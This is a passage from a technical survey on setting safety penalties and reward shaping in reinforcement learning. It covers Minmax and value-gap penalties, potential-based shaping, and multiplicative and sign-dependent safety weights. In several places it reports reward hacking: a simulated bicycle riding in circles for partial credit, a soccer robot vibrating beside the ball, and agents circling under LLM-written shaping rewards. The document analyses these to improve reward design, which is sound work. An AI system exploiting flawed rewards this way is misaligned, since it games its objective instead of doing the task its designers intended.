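They also sketch a version for random environments, where an action counts as unsafe if the risk of a violation is at least $p$ even with the best behaviour afterwards. The formula for this version divides by $q\gamma^{H} - p$, where $q$ is the chance that the violation comes within $H$ steps, and they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$. The divisor is therefore negative, and if rewards can be positive, no penalty satisfies the original inequality. The underlying difficulty is that a "safe" action can have a risk just below $p$ and an "unsafe" one a risk of exactly $p$. Both then lead to the penalty almost equally often, so even a huge penalty hardly distinguishes them.

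### Penalties when the agent can't fully control the risk

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, build the difference in risk into the formula. They study tasks without discounting, in which every episode ends either safely or in an unsafe state. The agent receives a fixed reward on entering the unsafe state, in place of the usual one. In the terms used earlier this is a gate with a negative floor, but since it applies only to the last step, it works almost exactly like a subtraction. They call the critical value the Minmax penalty:

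$$R_{\text{unsafe}} < (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

$D$ is the longest that an episode can last on average, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. $K$ measures control: it is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of ending safely. (Policies that make no difference to safety have to be left out, or $K$ would be 0.)

Two policies can differ in task reward by at most about $D(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$. If the safer policy lowers the chance of a violation by $K$, it lowers the expected penalty by $K$ times the penalty's size, and this reduction must be at least as large as the difference in task reward. When care reduces the risk of a crash from 30% to 20%, $K$ is 0.1, so the penalty must be ten times as large as it would be if care prevented an otherwise certain crash.

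Their example is a short chain of states with a reward of −1 per step. The safe goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If moves never go wrong, the agent prefers the unsafe state unless the reward for entering it is below −2. If each move goes wrong with probability 0.25, the first can lead to the wrong state and the second can leave the agent where it was. The formula then gives −4. But a direct calculation shows the safe route takes 2.33 steps on average when the first move works, so any reward below −2.33 for entering the unsafe state is enough.

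The 2023 paper presented its formula as exact, but this example contradicts that. On a later poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim only that the true value lies between two bounds that depend on $D$ and $K$. They add that computing it accurately is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every environment.

As a practical shortcut, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty using the state values that most reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate. A state's value is the return the agent can expect from there. They record the lowest and highest estimates so far and use the gap between them as the penalty. This gap can only widen, so the penalty can grow during training but never shrink. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty as its whole method, which works with any algorithm that estimates values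 and adds nothing new to tune.

The gap doesn't depend on whether the values are positive or negative. For the car that drives forever, with the record starting at 0, the gap is about 100 whether the reward is −1 or +1 per step. The car needs roughly that penalty at −1 but none at +1, where the method's unnecessary penalty doesn't harm the optimal policy but may slow learning.

One of the 2023 experiments used a navigation task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of benchmark tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a series of goals without touching hazards. In a modified version, touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm and two designed to keep violations under a limit all learned fast, risky routes that often ended in collisions. The value-gap penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, but returns were lower. In a small grid world with lava, the learned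 penalty was larger when the agent's moves were less reliable, as the theory predicts.

The method did less well in the original navigation task, where the episode continues after a collision. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it still had fewer violations than the other algorithms but struggled to earn rewards. This makes sense, since the gap is large enough to outweigh everything the agent could still earn, and here the agent incurs it on every step it spends in a hazard.

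For violations that don't end the episode, designers can set the penalty by deciding how many extra steps the agent should take to avoid one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) sets the penalty for entering a bad region to a multiple of the step penalty. When moves never go wrong, the multiple is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid the region. If the step penalty is 0.1 and the multiple is 20, the penalty for entering a bad region is 2, and the agent will take up to 20 extra steps to avoid it. The paper applies the multiple again for the worst regions, so their penalty is 40. The rule relies on negative step rewards, because if each step had a reward of +0.1, multiplying by 20 would turn the penalty into a bonus.

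### When a large penalty teaches inaction

Even if a larger penalty never harms the optimal policy, it can make that policy harder to find. The agent learns by trial and error, and a large penalty can make every attempt look like a mistake. The problem is worst with sparse rewards, where early attempts earn almost nothing to offset the penalties.

The robot arm from earlier earns 1 for placing a glass on a shelf and loses $c$ if it breaks something. An attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ and breaks something with probability $b$ has an expected score of $s - cb$. Keeping still scores 0. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for an untrained arm, a hasty trained arm and a careful trained arm.

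| Behaviour | Success | Breakage | Score at $c = 0.01$ | Score at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained attempt | 1% | 50% | 0.005 | −0.49 |
| Trained and hasty | 95% | 20% | 0.948 | 0.75 |
| Trained and careful | 90% | 1% | 0.900 | 0.89 |

With a penalty of 1, careful behaviour scores highest, but the untrained arm can't do that yet, so it scores highest by keeping still. With a penalty of 0.01, the untrained arm scores higher by trying, but once trained it scores higher by being hasty. Careful behaviour scores higher than hasty behaviour only when the penalty is above about 0.26, and the untrained arm scores higher by trying than by keeping still only when the penalty is below 0.02, so no fixed penalty meets both conditions.

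Partial credit for moving the glass closer to the shelf can ease the conflict, because only an arm that tries can earn it.

An early set of experiments with SafeLife, a grid world in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules, shows how abrupt the change can be. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when researchers trained agents with many different penalties for side effects, meaning damage to patterns that had nothing to do with the task. They scored the trained agents by

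$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

In the first task, agents had to build new patterns without disturbing the old ones. At every penalty tried, the trained agents scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. Some earned fairly high rewards and others caused little damage, but none did both.

The second task, removing patterns, was easier. Varying the penalty coefficient below about 0.35 made little difference to rewards or side effects. Above that, performance fell quickly, and side effects then dropped to nearly zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. Safety improved only after performance had collapsed, so no coefficient gave good results on both, and for part of the range both were poor.

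In the third task, agents had to find an exit and could walk through either a fragile region or a robust one that soon repaired itself. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and the agents did not reliably choose the robust region at any setting. A penalty can make damage unattractive, but the agent also has to learn which actions cause it.

The discount factor mattered for the building task too. Untrained agents often created a pattern and then accidentally destroyed it some steps later. The researchers kept $\gamma$ at 0.97 so that doing so would still earn a positive reward overall. If a pattern is worth 1, creating it and losing it 20 steps later is worth $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 0.46. Without discounting, the same sequence would be worth nothing, and the agents would have had no reason to start building.

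### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The opposite mistake is to set the penalty low enough for a beginner and leave it there. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for this mistake in published research on self-driving cars by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate scored the crash higher, though presumably everyone would prefer the parked car.

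They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds. The break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 100 points for a crash. A successful trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores −95, and staying parked scores 0. Driving breaks even at 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres. For any penalty of at least 5, the break-even distance in kilometres equals the penalty. With a smaller penalty, even a trip that is certain to end in a crash scores more than staying parked. To make driving worthwhile only for a car that crashes less than once in 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000.

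The result also depends on the reward for staying parked. Suppose the designer discourages dawdling by subtracting 20 from the reward of a car that never leaves. With the same penalty of 100, driving then breaks even with parking at one crash per 30 kilometres, so the safety standard is more than three times as lax.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. This gap is so wide that it doesn't matter that the figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, or that one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which most of the projects used in training and which would make a crash late in a trip count for even less.

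The inaction problem is the obvious defence of a small crash penalty, because an untrained car would learn not to move if the penalty were as large as it should be. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. All eight research groups that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. That may well explain the low penalties, since a car that drives badly is easier to train to move when the crash penalty is small.

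Their answer is to separate the penalty that defines good driving from the one the car trains with. The designer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that the full penalty doesn't stop it from moving. Alternatively, the training penalty could start small and rise to its full value as the car improves. For the arm in the table, the penalty would start at around 0.01 and rise to 1 as successes become more common. At each stage it has to stay below $s/b$, the ratio of successes to breakages, or the arm will do better by keeping still.

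## What potential-based shaping preserves

Partial credit, such as a reward for moving the glass closer to the shelf, is a form of reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards to guide the agent towards the goal. The agent may earn more by collecting partial credit than by finishing the job. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of extra reward, potential-based shaping, that never changes which policy is best, so designers can add it without spoiling the task but can't use it to deter a violation.

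### Collecting partial credit forever

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who also describe a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

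Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designer adds 3 to each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1, so without discounting the agent can earn more than 100 by never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then loses 2, as it did under the original rewards.

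Language models make the same mistake when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In one, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. The environment's reward for success is at most 1, so 50 steps forward were worth at least as much as reaching the goal.

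Other functions worked well. Over ten training runs, the model's first attempts raised average success on the key task from 2.3% to 58.3%, though results varied widely between runs. On a task where the agent must get past lava, however, they lowered success from 64% to 38%. Wang and colleagues then gave the model the training results and a description of common failures, and let it revise its functions. Success rose to 97.6% on the key task but only to 54% on the lava task, still below the 64% achieved without shaping.

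### The theorem and its converse

Let $\Phi$ be a function that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. Potential-based shaping adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that in an endless discounted task, adding $F$ leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the shaping rewards over $T$ steps:

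$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so it cancels. If the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, which leaves

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ does not depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the whole ranking of policies unchanged. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore also remain nearly optimal.

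Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the idea as a rule that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop must add up to zero. With discounting, a loop can earn some shaping reward. If the potential is −10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays where it is receives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ on every step. Over an infinite run, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting, the same total that any other policy gets from shaping if it starts from the same state. The agent can therefore earn shaping reward on a loop but can't increase its total by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this distinction because people sometimes claim that loops never earn shaping reward.

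Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, it must be a potential difference to preserve the best policies in every environment and under every task reward. Any other extra reward of this kind makes a wrong policy the best one in some environment under some task reward.

The converse still allows an extra reward that isn't a potential difference to leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. For example, if touching a wall only slows a robot down, subtracting 3 for each touch doesn't change its best policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proved that such exceptions exist in every non-trivial environment. They also built a method that converts any bonus into one that preserves the best policy. It uses the agent's own value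 estimates to check whether the bonus would change which action is best, and corrects the bonus only if it would.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the method outperformed an agent trained with an ordinary curiosity bonus, which earlier potential-based methods had failed to do. But a correction based on value estimates is less reliable when those estimates are inaccurate, whereas potentials cancel regardless of what the agent has learned.

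### The penalty that pays itself back

Potential-based shaping adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to both sides of the deterrence condition, so the gap between the best safe behaviour and the best violating behaviour stays the same. If the task reward makes a violating policy optimal, no potential-based penalty, however large, will deter it.

Suppose a robot walks near a cliff, a fall ends the episode, and there is no discounting. The designer sets the potential to −5 at the cliff edge and 0 everywhere else, including after a fall.

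| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Safe ground to edge | −5 |
| Edge to safe ground | +5 |
| Edge to fall | +5 |

Stepping onto the edge appears to cost 5 points, but the robot gets them back however it leaves, even if it falls.

Now suppose the robot receives a reward of -1 on every step. It can walk home in 10 steps, or reach the edge in one step and fall on the next. The table compares its returns under the potential and under an ordinary penalty of 20 for falling.

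| Route | Task reward only | With potential | With fall penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk home | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Fall | −2 | −2 | −22 | −22 |

Only the fall penalty deters falling. The potential just changes when the robot loses reward. With both in place, it loses 6 when it steps onto the edge and 16 when it falls, instead of 1 and then 21.

Potential-based shaping is useful when a violation comes long after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the robot steps onto an icy slope, slides for five steps and then falls, which carries a penalty of 20. If every state on the slope has a potential of −20, the robot loses 20 as soon as it steps onto the ice. Sliding brings no further shaping reward, and at the bottom a shaping reward of +20 cancels the fall penalty. The total is the same as before, but the loss now comes on the step where the robot made the mistake, so the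 learning algorithm doesn't have to trace it back through the slide.

Using a potential to apply the penalty earlier does not reduce how large it must be. In Massiani and colleagues' example of a robot on a shelf, ending the episode at the edge cut the required penalty from 295 to about 1. With a potential, the required penalty stays at 295, because the potential brings the final penalty forward only at its discounted value.

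The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can achieve from there. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Designers don't know this function in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, an agent received a reward of −1 per step as it crossed a grid, and its moves went as intended 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the reward includes a safety penalty, the estimate should include it, which gives low potentials to states where a violation is likely.

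Potential-based shaping is a natural fit for rules with a deadline. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to avoid violations, and this policy takes over whenever the main policy proposes an action that is too risky. One of the paper's rules, for the Atari game Seaquest, requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The backup policy's cost signal stays at zero until the submarine breaks a rule, so it doesn't reflect how close the deadline is.

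Suppose a late return loses 1 point. The designer could lower the potential by 1/30 on each step that the submarine stays down with a diver. The submarine would lose a little on each of those steps, recover those losses if it surfaced in time, and still lose 1 point in total if it was late. Goodall and Belardinelli note that reward shaping can be used in their framework to speed up learning.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

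The robot gets its 5 points back because the potential after the fall is zero. In a task that ends after $T$ steps, shaping adds $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The agent influences where and when the episode ends, so $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ can differ between policies. Grześ (2017) showed that a non-zero potential in a terminal state can change what the agent learns to do. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that designers also have to do this when a time limit cuts an episode short.

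If the designer in the cliff example sets the potential to −5 at the bottom as well as at the edge, the robot does not regain the 5 points it lost at the edge when it falls. Its return for falling drops from −2 to −7, which is still better than −10 for walking home. With a potential of −9 instead, the return for falling would be −11, and the robot would walk home. A negative potential in a terminal state therefore acts as an ordinary subtracted penalty, and it has to be just as large to change the robot's choice.

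A positive terminal potential gives the agent a bonus for ending the episode. With discounting, the bonus is larger the sooner the episode ends, even if every terminal state has the same potential. If that potential is 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, ending after 20 steps adds 8.2 to the return, ending after 100 steps adds 3.7, and never ending adds nothing. An agent may then crash because crashing is the quickest way to end the episode.

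Designers can introduce this bias by accident. Suppose a car starts 50 metres from its destination, and its potential is minus the remaining distance. The potential is zero at the destination, as it should be, but −30 if the car crashes 30 metres short. Leaving it at −30 penalises the crash by 30. Correcting it to zero gives the car a reward of 30 at the moment it crashes. Without discounting, shaping then adds 50 in total whether the car crashes or arrives, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But early in training, the car receives a large reward for crashing and only small ones for driving on, so it may take a long time to learn not to crash.

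### Constant shifts and first estimates

A potential with the same value $k$ in every state adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that, in an endless task, adding a constant $b$ to every reward is therefore the same as using a potential of $b/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 corresponds to a potential of −100. By the theorem, the shift preserves the best policy.

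When the task can end, the terminal potential has to be zero, and the last step gets an extra 100 instead of an extra 1. This lump sum is what an extra 1 on that step and every later one would have been worth. A designer who adds only the constant leaves it out, which is how a constant could make the car in the earlier example crash or circle forever. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues' 2022 work on reward shifting overlooks this condition. (The guarantee also lapses if a safety factor multiplies the reward after the shift.)

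Even when a shift preserves the best policy, it can change how the agent explores, because it has the same effect as changing the estimates that Q-learning starts from. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners with the same experiences. One starts from estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. When they first update an estimate, both find the same error:

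$$\delta = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_0(s',a') - Q_0(s,a)$$

The shaped learner gets the potentials through its reward, while the other learner gets them through its starting estimates for $s'$ and $s$. The two learners therefore have equal errors and make equal corrections, so the second learner's estimates stay above the first's by $\Phi(s)$ throughout training. This difference is the same for every action in a state. The usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners behave identically.

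Subtracting 1 from every reward in an endless task with $\gamma = 0.99$ is therefore like raising every starting estimate by 100. The estimates become optimistic, so each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, and it moves on to one it hasn't tried. Adding 1 makes the estimates pessimistic, and the agent tends to repeat the first action that works.

The sign of the task reward affects how many violations happen during training, even when it doesn't change the best policy. Suppose an agent starts with estimates of 0, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates by a tenth of the error. Suppose also that it tries a safe action first. If the reward is −1, the estimate for that action falls to −0.1, and an untried violation at 0 now looks better. If the reward is +1, the estimate rises to 0.1 and the agent never tries the violation. Practical algorithms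 add some random actions, so the second agent would eventually try the violation too, but less often than the first.

Pessimism can also delay an agent's first arrival at a goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the agent's estimates start too low, but grows only polynomially if they start too high and the environment is deterministic.

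Müller and Kudenko used this connection to make shaping more effective. When an agent first tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$, where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the starting estimate. A step towards a higher potential should pass this test and a step towards a lower one should fail it. If the task reward is far from the threshold, it can drown out the potential. Their solution is to add a constant to every step except the last:

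$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}} - r$$

Here $r$ is the usual task reward per step. In a grid world that gave a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when $b$ had this value.

The results were less consistent when every step had a reward of −1. With starting estimates of 0, the formula gives $b = 1$, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20 at a discount factor of 0.95. Ending an episode in any way, including by reaching the time limit, then brought a large positive shaping reward. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to the place where time had run out.

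They also tested shifts with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step has a reward of −1, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and did best with 1. In CartPole, where each step earns +1, any positive shift kept performance close to zero. A shift of 1 in CartPole corresponds to a potential of −100, so the agent would receive about 100 when the pole falls, which may explain the failure.

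### Potentials that change during training

A designer who doesn't know which states are dangerous may want to learn the potential during training, for example from a safety critic, which is a learned estimate of future violations. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potentials still cancel if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives:

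$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which can break this pairing. Bahrpeyma warns that if a program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum. Recomputing both from the current potential function avoids the mismatch, but the learner's problem then changes slightly after each update.

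Potentials that depend on the action carry a further risk of changing the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns such a potential from a designer's arbitrary advice, and claimed that it preserves the best policy if the potential starts at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this claim is wrong. In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every term cancels except $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which can favour one action over another once the potential has changed from zero.

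Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their alternative steers the agent's actions towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. The agent ends up with the policy that is best under the task reward, even if the advice was bad. If the advice was to avoid a violation that the task reward favours, the agent will therefore go back to committing that violation unless the reward also contains a lasting penalty.

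## Penalties that multiply the reward

A subtracted penalty that deters violations in one task may be far too small in another, where the rewards are larger. A multiplicative penalty grows with the reward. Multiplying a reward $r$ by a factor $m$ is the same as subtracting a fixed share of it:

$$m\,r = r - (1-m)\,r$$

With $m = 0.5$, the penalty is 5 when the reward is 10 and 500 when the reward is 1,000. There is no penalty when the reward is 0. When the reward is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus because halving the reward raises it, for example from −10 to −5.

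### Which factors deter a violation

Suppose the safe action earns $s$ and the violating action would earn $v$ without the penalty. The factor deters the violation if

$$s > m\,v$$

If $v$ is positive, dividing by it gives $m < s/v$, so the factor must be below the ratio of the safe reward to the violating one. If $v$ is negative, dividing reverses the inequality, so the factor must be above that ratio.

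| Safe reward | Violating reward | Factors that deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | below 0.91 |
| 1 | 10 | below 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | none (always a tie) |
| 0 | 1 | below 0 |
| −1 | 1 | below −1 |
| −10 | −9 | above 1.11 |

Only the first two rows have a solution between 0 and 1. In the last row, the factor has to make a negative reward more negative, so it must be greater than 1. If every reward were known to be negative, a designer could penalize violations by doubling the reward. But doubling would reward violations once rewards turned positive, as they do when the half cheetah learns to run. The same algebra applies when a language model's reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score.

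The condition also assumes that the violation changes only the reward on its own step. If it changes the return from the next step onwards from $V$ to $V'$, the condition becomes

$$s + \gamma V > m\,v + \gamma V'$$

The factor doesn't scale $V'$, so it can't deter a violation when the reward comes later. Suppose the robot arm, which earns 1 for placing a glass on a shelf, breaks another glass on step 5 and finishes on step 20. The factor multiplies the reward on step 5, which was already 0, so the arm still earns the full 1 on step 20. It does as well as a careful arm that takes 20 steps, and better than a careful arm that takes 25. Some designs therefore also scale the rewards on later steps.

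### Adding a constant before multiplying

An obvious remedy for negative rewards is to add a constant $b$ to every reward before applying the factor, but this also changes how strongly the factor deters violations. Suppose the safe action earns 0 and the violation earns 1. No factor between 0 and 1 then deters the violation. If the designer adds 1 to both rewards, any factor below 0.5 deters it. If the designer adds 99, any factor below 0.99 does.

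Multiplying out shows why:

$$m\,(r+b) = (r+b) - (1-m)\,r - (1-m)\,b$$

The last term subtracts an ordinary penalty of $(1-m)b$. When $b$ is much larger than the task rewards, this term dominates and the multiplicative penalty works almost exactly like a subtraction. The designer then has to choose $b$ as carefully as any other penalty.

Raising the rewards until the lowest one is exactly 0 isn't enough. If rewards range from −1 to 1, adding 1 turns a safe −1 into 0 and a violating 1 into 2. Even a factor of 0 then only produces a tie. Adding 3 turns them into 2 and 4, and any factor below 0.5 works. (In tasks where the agent controls the length of the episode, the constant can also make it stall, as with the car that drove around forever.)

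### Factors applied to shaping rewards

Potential-based shaping is harmless because the shaping rewards cancel over an episode, and a factor stops them from cancelling. If the designer multiplies each shaping reward $F_t$ by that step's factor $m_t$, the total is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t m_t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) - \sum_t \gamma^t (1-m_t)\,F_t$$

The last sum depends on when the agent commits violations. The agent loses reward if it commits them while the potential rises, and gains some if it commits them while the potential falls.

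Suppose a car's potential is minus its distance to the goal, and its shaping reward is multiplied by 0.5 whenever it speeds. Without discounting, the car earns 5 by driving five metres forward within the limit and loses 5 by reversing the same distance within the limit. If it speeds only while reversing, it loses 2.5 instead, so every round trip gains 2.5. The factor brings back the problem of the bicycle that rode in circles, and the car now has to break the speed limit to profit from it.

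The designer can avoid this by applying the factor to the task reward first and adding the shaping reward afterwards. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers any task reward, including one already multiplied by a factor, so $m\,r + F$ has the same best policies as $m\,r$. This order doesn't help if $m\,r$ itself favours the violation.

### Measuring the reward from its lowest value

Several safe-learning algorithms compute the factor from a safety critic, so the reward can fall on a risky step before any violation happens. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, use a critic that estimates $q$, the probability that the agent will keep its total cost for the episode within a limit. Cost here is a separate count of violations. The agent receives

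$$r' = r\,q^k$$

where a larger exponent $k$ punishes risk more severely.

One of their examples amounts to a choice between a risky action worth 200, which exceeds the limit half the time, and a safe action worth 20. With $k = 1$, the risky action is still worth 100. With $k = 4$, it is worth 12.5, less than the safe action, because $0.5^4$ is less than 20/200. In a second example, the safer action stays within the limit only 70% of the time. It has the higher value at $k = 8$, about 1.15 compared with 0.78, but both values approach 0 as $k$ goes to infinity, so the actions tie in the limit.

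Mhamed and Gu state that if rewards are never negative and $k$ goes to infinity, the best policy always stays within the limit. The second example shows that this requires a completely safe policy that earns something. Even when such a policy exists, the claim can fail if rewards are delayed. Suppose a first action earns nothing and exceeds the limit half the time, but when it doesn't, the agent can then collect 1,000 in complete safety. The factor on the first step is 0, but this has no effect because that step earns nothing anyway. When the agent collects the 1,000, the risk is over and the factor is 1. The expected reward from the gamble is about 500, far more than the 20 from a safe alternative.

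When a task has negative rewards, the algorithm adds a constant to make them non-negative. In tests with a simulated ball, the constant was 1.5 for rolling in a circle, 1 for running, 0.1 for reaching a goal and 0.05 for gathering objects. It was 0 in a test with a cart and pole. In the circle task, a ball that rolls the wrong way earns a negative reward. The constant increases the loss on a step that is certain to exceed the limit by up to 1.5. In the gathering task, the ball earns 10 for each blue ball it collects and nothing on the steps in between, so the constant gives the factor a positive reward to reduce on those steps.

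Multiplication also fails when everything the agent does is unsafe, because every reward is then 0. An untrained agent in the cart task exceeds the cost limit nearly every time. The algorithm therefore has an optional term that subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost when $q$ is low, and the cart, gathering and running experiments used it. In the ball tasks the algorithm had lower costs during training than four other safe-learning methods. Its final returns were similar to theirs in most tasks and much higher in gathering. These results can't show how the factor behaves on negative rewards, because the constant was added to remove them.

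Bührer, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiplicative Value Function for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, measure from the lowest value without a hand-picked constant. They multiply estimated returns instead of single rewards. One network estimates the return $V$ as if there were no safety rule, and a safety critic estimates the probability $p$ of a violation. The algorithm combines them as

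$$V' = (1-p)\,(V - V_{\min}) + V_{\min}$$

where $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that the first network estimates for any state. Multiplying out gives $(1-p)V + p\,V_{\min}$, so the formula treats a violation as if it led to the worst return available.

The formula handles negative returns correctly. Suppose the lowest return is −100, a safe route has a return of −50, and a risky route has a return of −20 with a 50% chance of a violation. A plain product would raise the risky route's return to −10. The formula lowers it to −60, so the agent chooses the safe route. Adding a constant to every return, or multiplying every return by 10, doesn't change the choice. If the safe route's return were −25, a violation risk above 6.25% would deter the agent, since the penalty is $p$ times the 80 points between −20 and −100.

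The penalty disappears when all the returns are equal. An agent that has a sparse reward and hasn't yet succeeded may estimate a value of 0 everywhere. $V_{\min}$ is then also 0, and a careless route scores the same as a careful one. The value-gap penalty from Nangue Tasse and colleagues has the same limitation because it also depends on the spread of estimated values.

Bührer and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the two estimates separate. The true value of a state drops sharply at the edge of an obstacle, which is hard for a single network to learn. They added the method to two standard algorithms and report faster and more stable learning. The four test environments included a safety version of Lunar Lander, a game whose usual reward subtracts points for fuel, so negative returns can occur. A robot trained only in simulation also navigated a real cluttered room. The paper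 leaves a theoretical justification to future work.

### Weights that depend on the sign

A factor below zero turns a positive reward into a loss, so it can deter violations that no factor between 0 and 1 would deter. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use a weight that falls slowly at first and turns negative once the expected cost passes a limit. Let $C$ be the cost so far in the episode plus the safety critic's estimate of the cost still to come, and let $d$ be the limit. The weight is

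$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\left(1 - b^{\,C-d}\right)$$

They use a base of $b = 3$ and a limit of $d = 25$, which makes the fraction in front practically 1.

| Expected total cost | Weight | Reward of +1 becomes | Reward of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 24 | 0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| 27 | −8 | −8 | +8 |

Zhang and Guo designed the weight to imitate a gate with a large negative floor, and their explanation refers to an "original positive reward". The weight works as intended when rewards are positive. When rewards are negative, a negative weight turns them into a bonus, so an agent gains by exceeding the limit and then doing the task as badly as it can. The bonus grows quickly, and at 10 units over the limit the weight is −59,048. A reward of 0 stays at 0 however far the agent exceeds the limit.

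The algorithm makes this worse by adjusting the policy directly through the weight. When the reward is positive, training lowers the expected cost to raise the weight. When the reward is negative, a lower weight gives a higher score, so the same calculation raises the expected cost.

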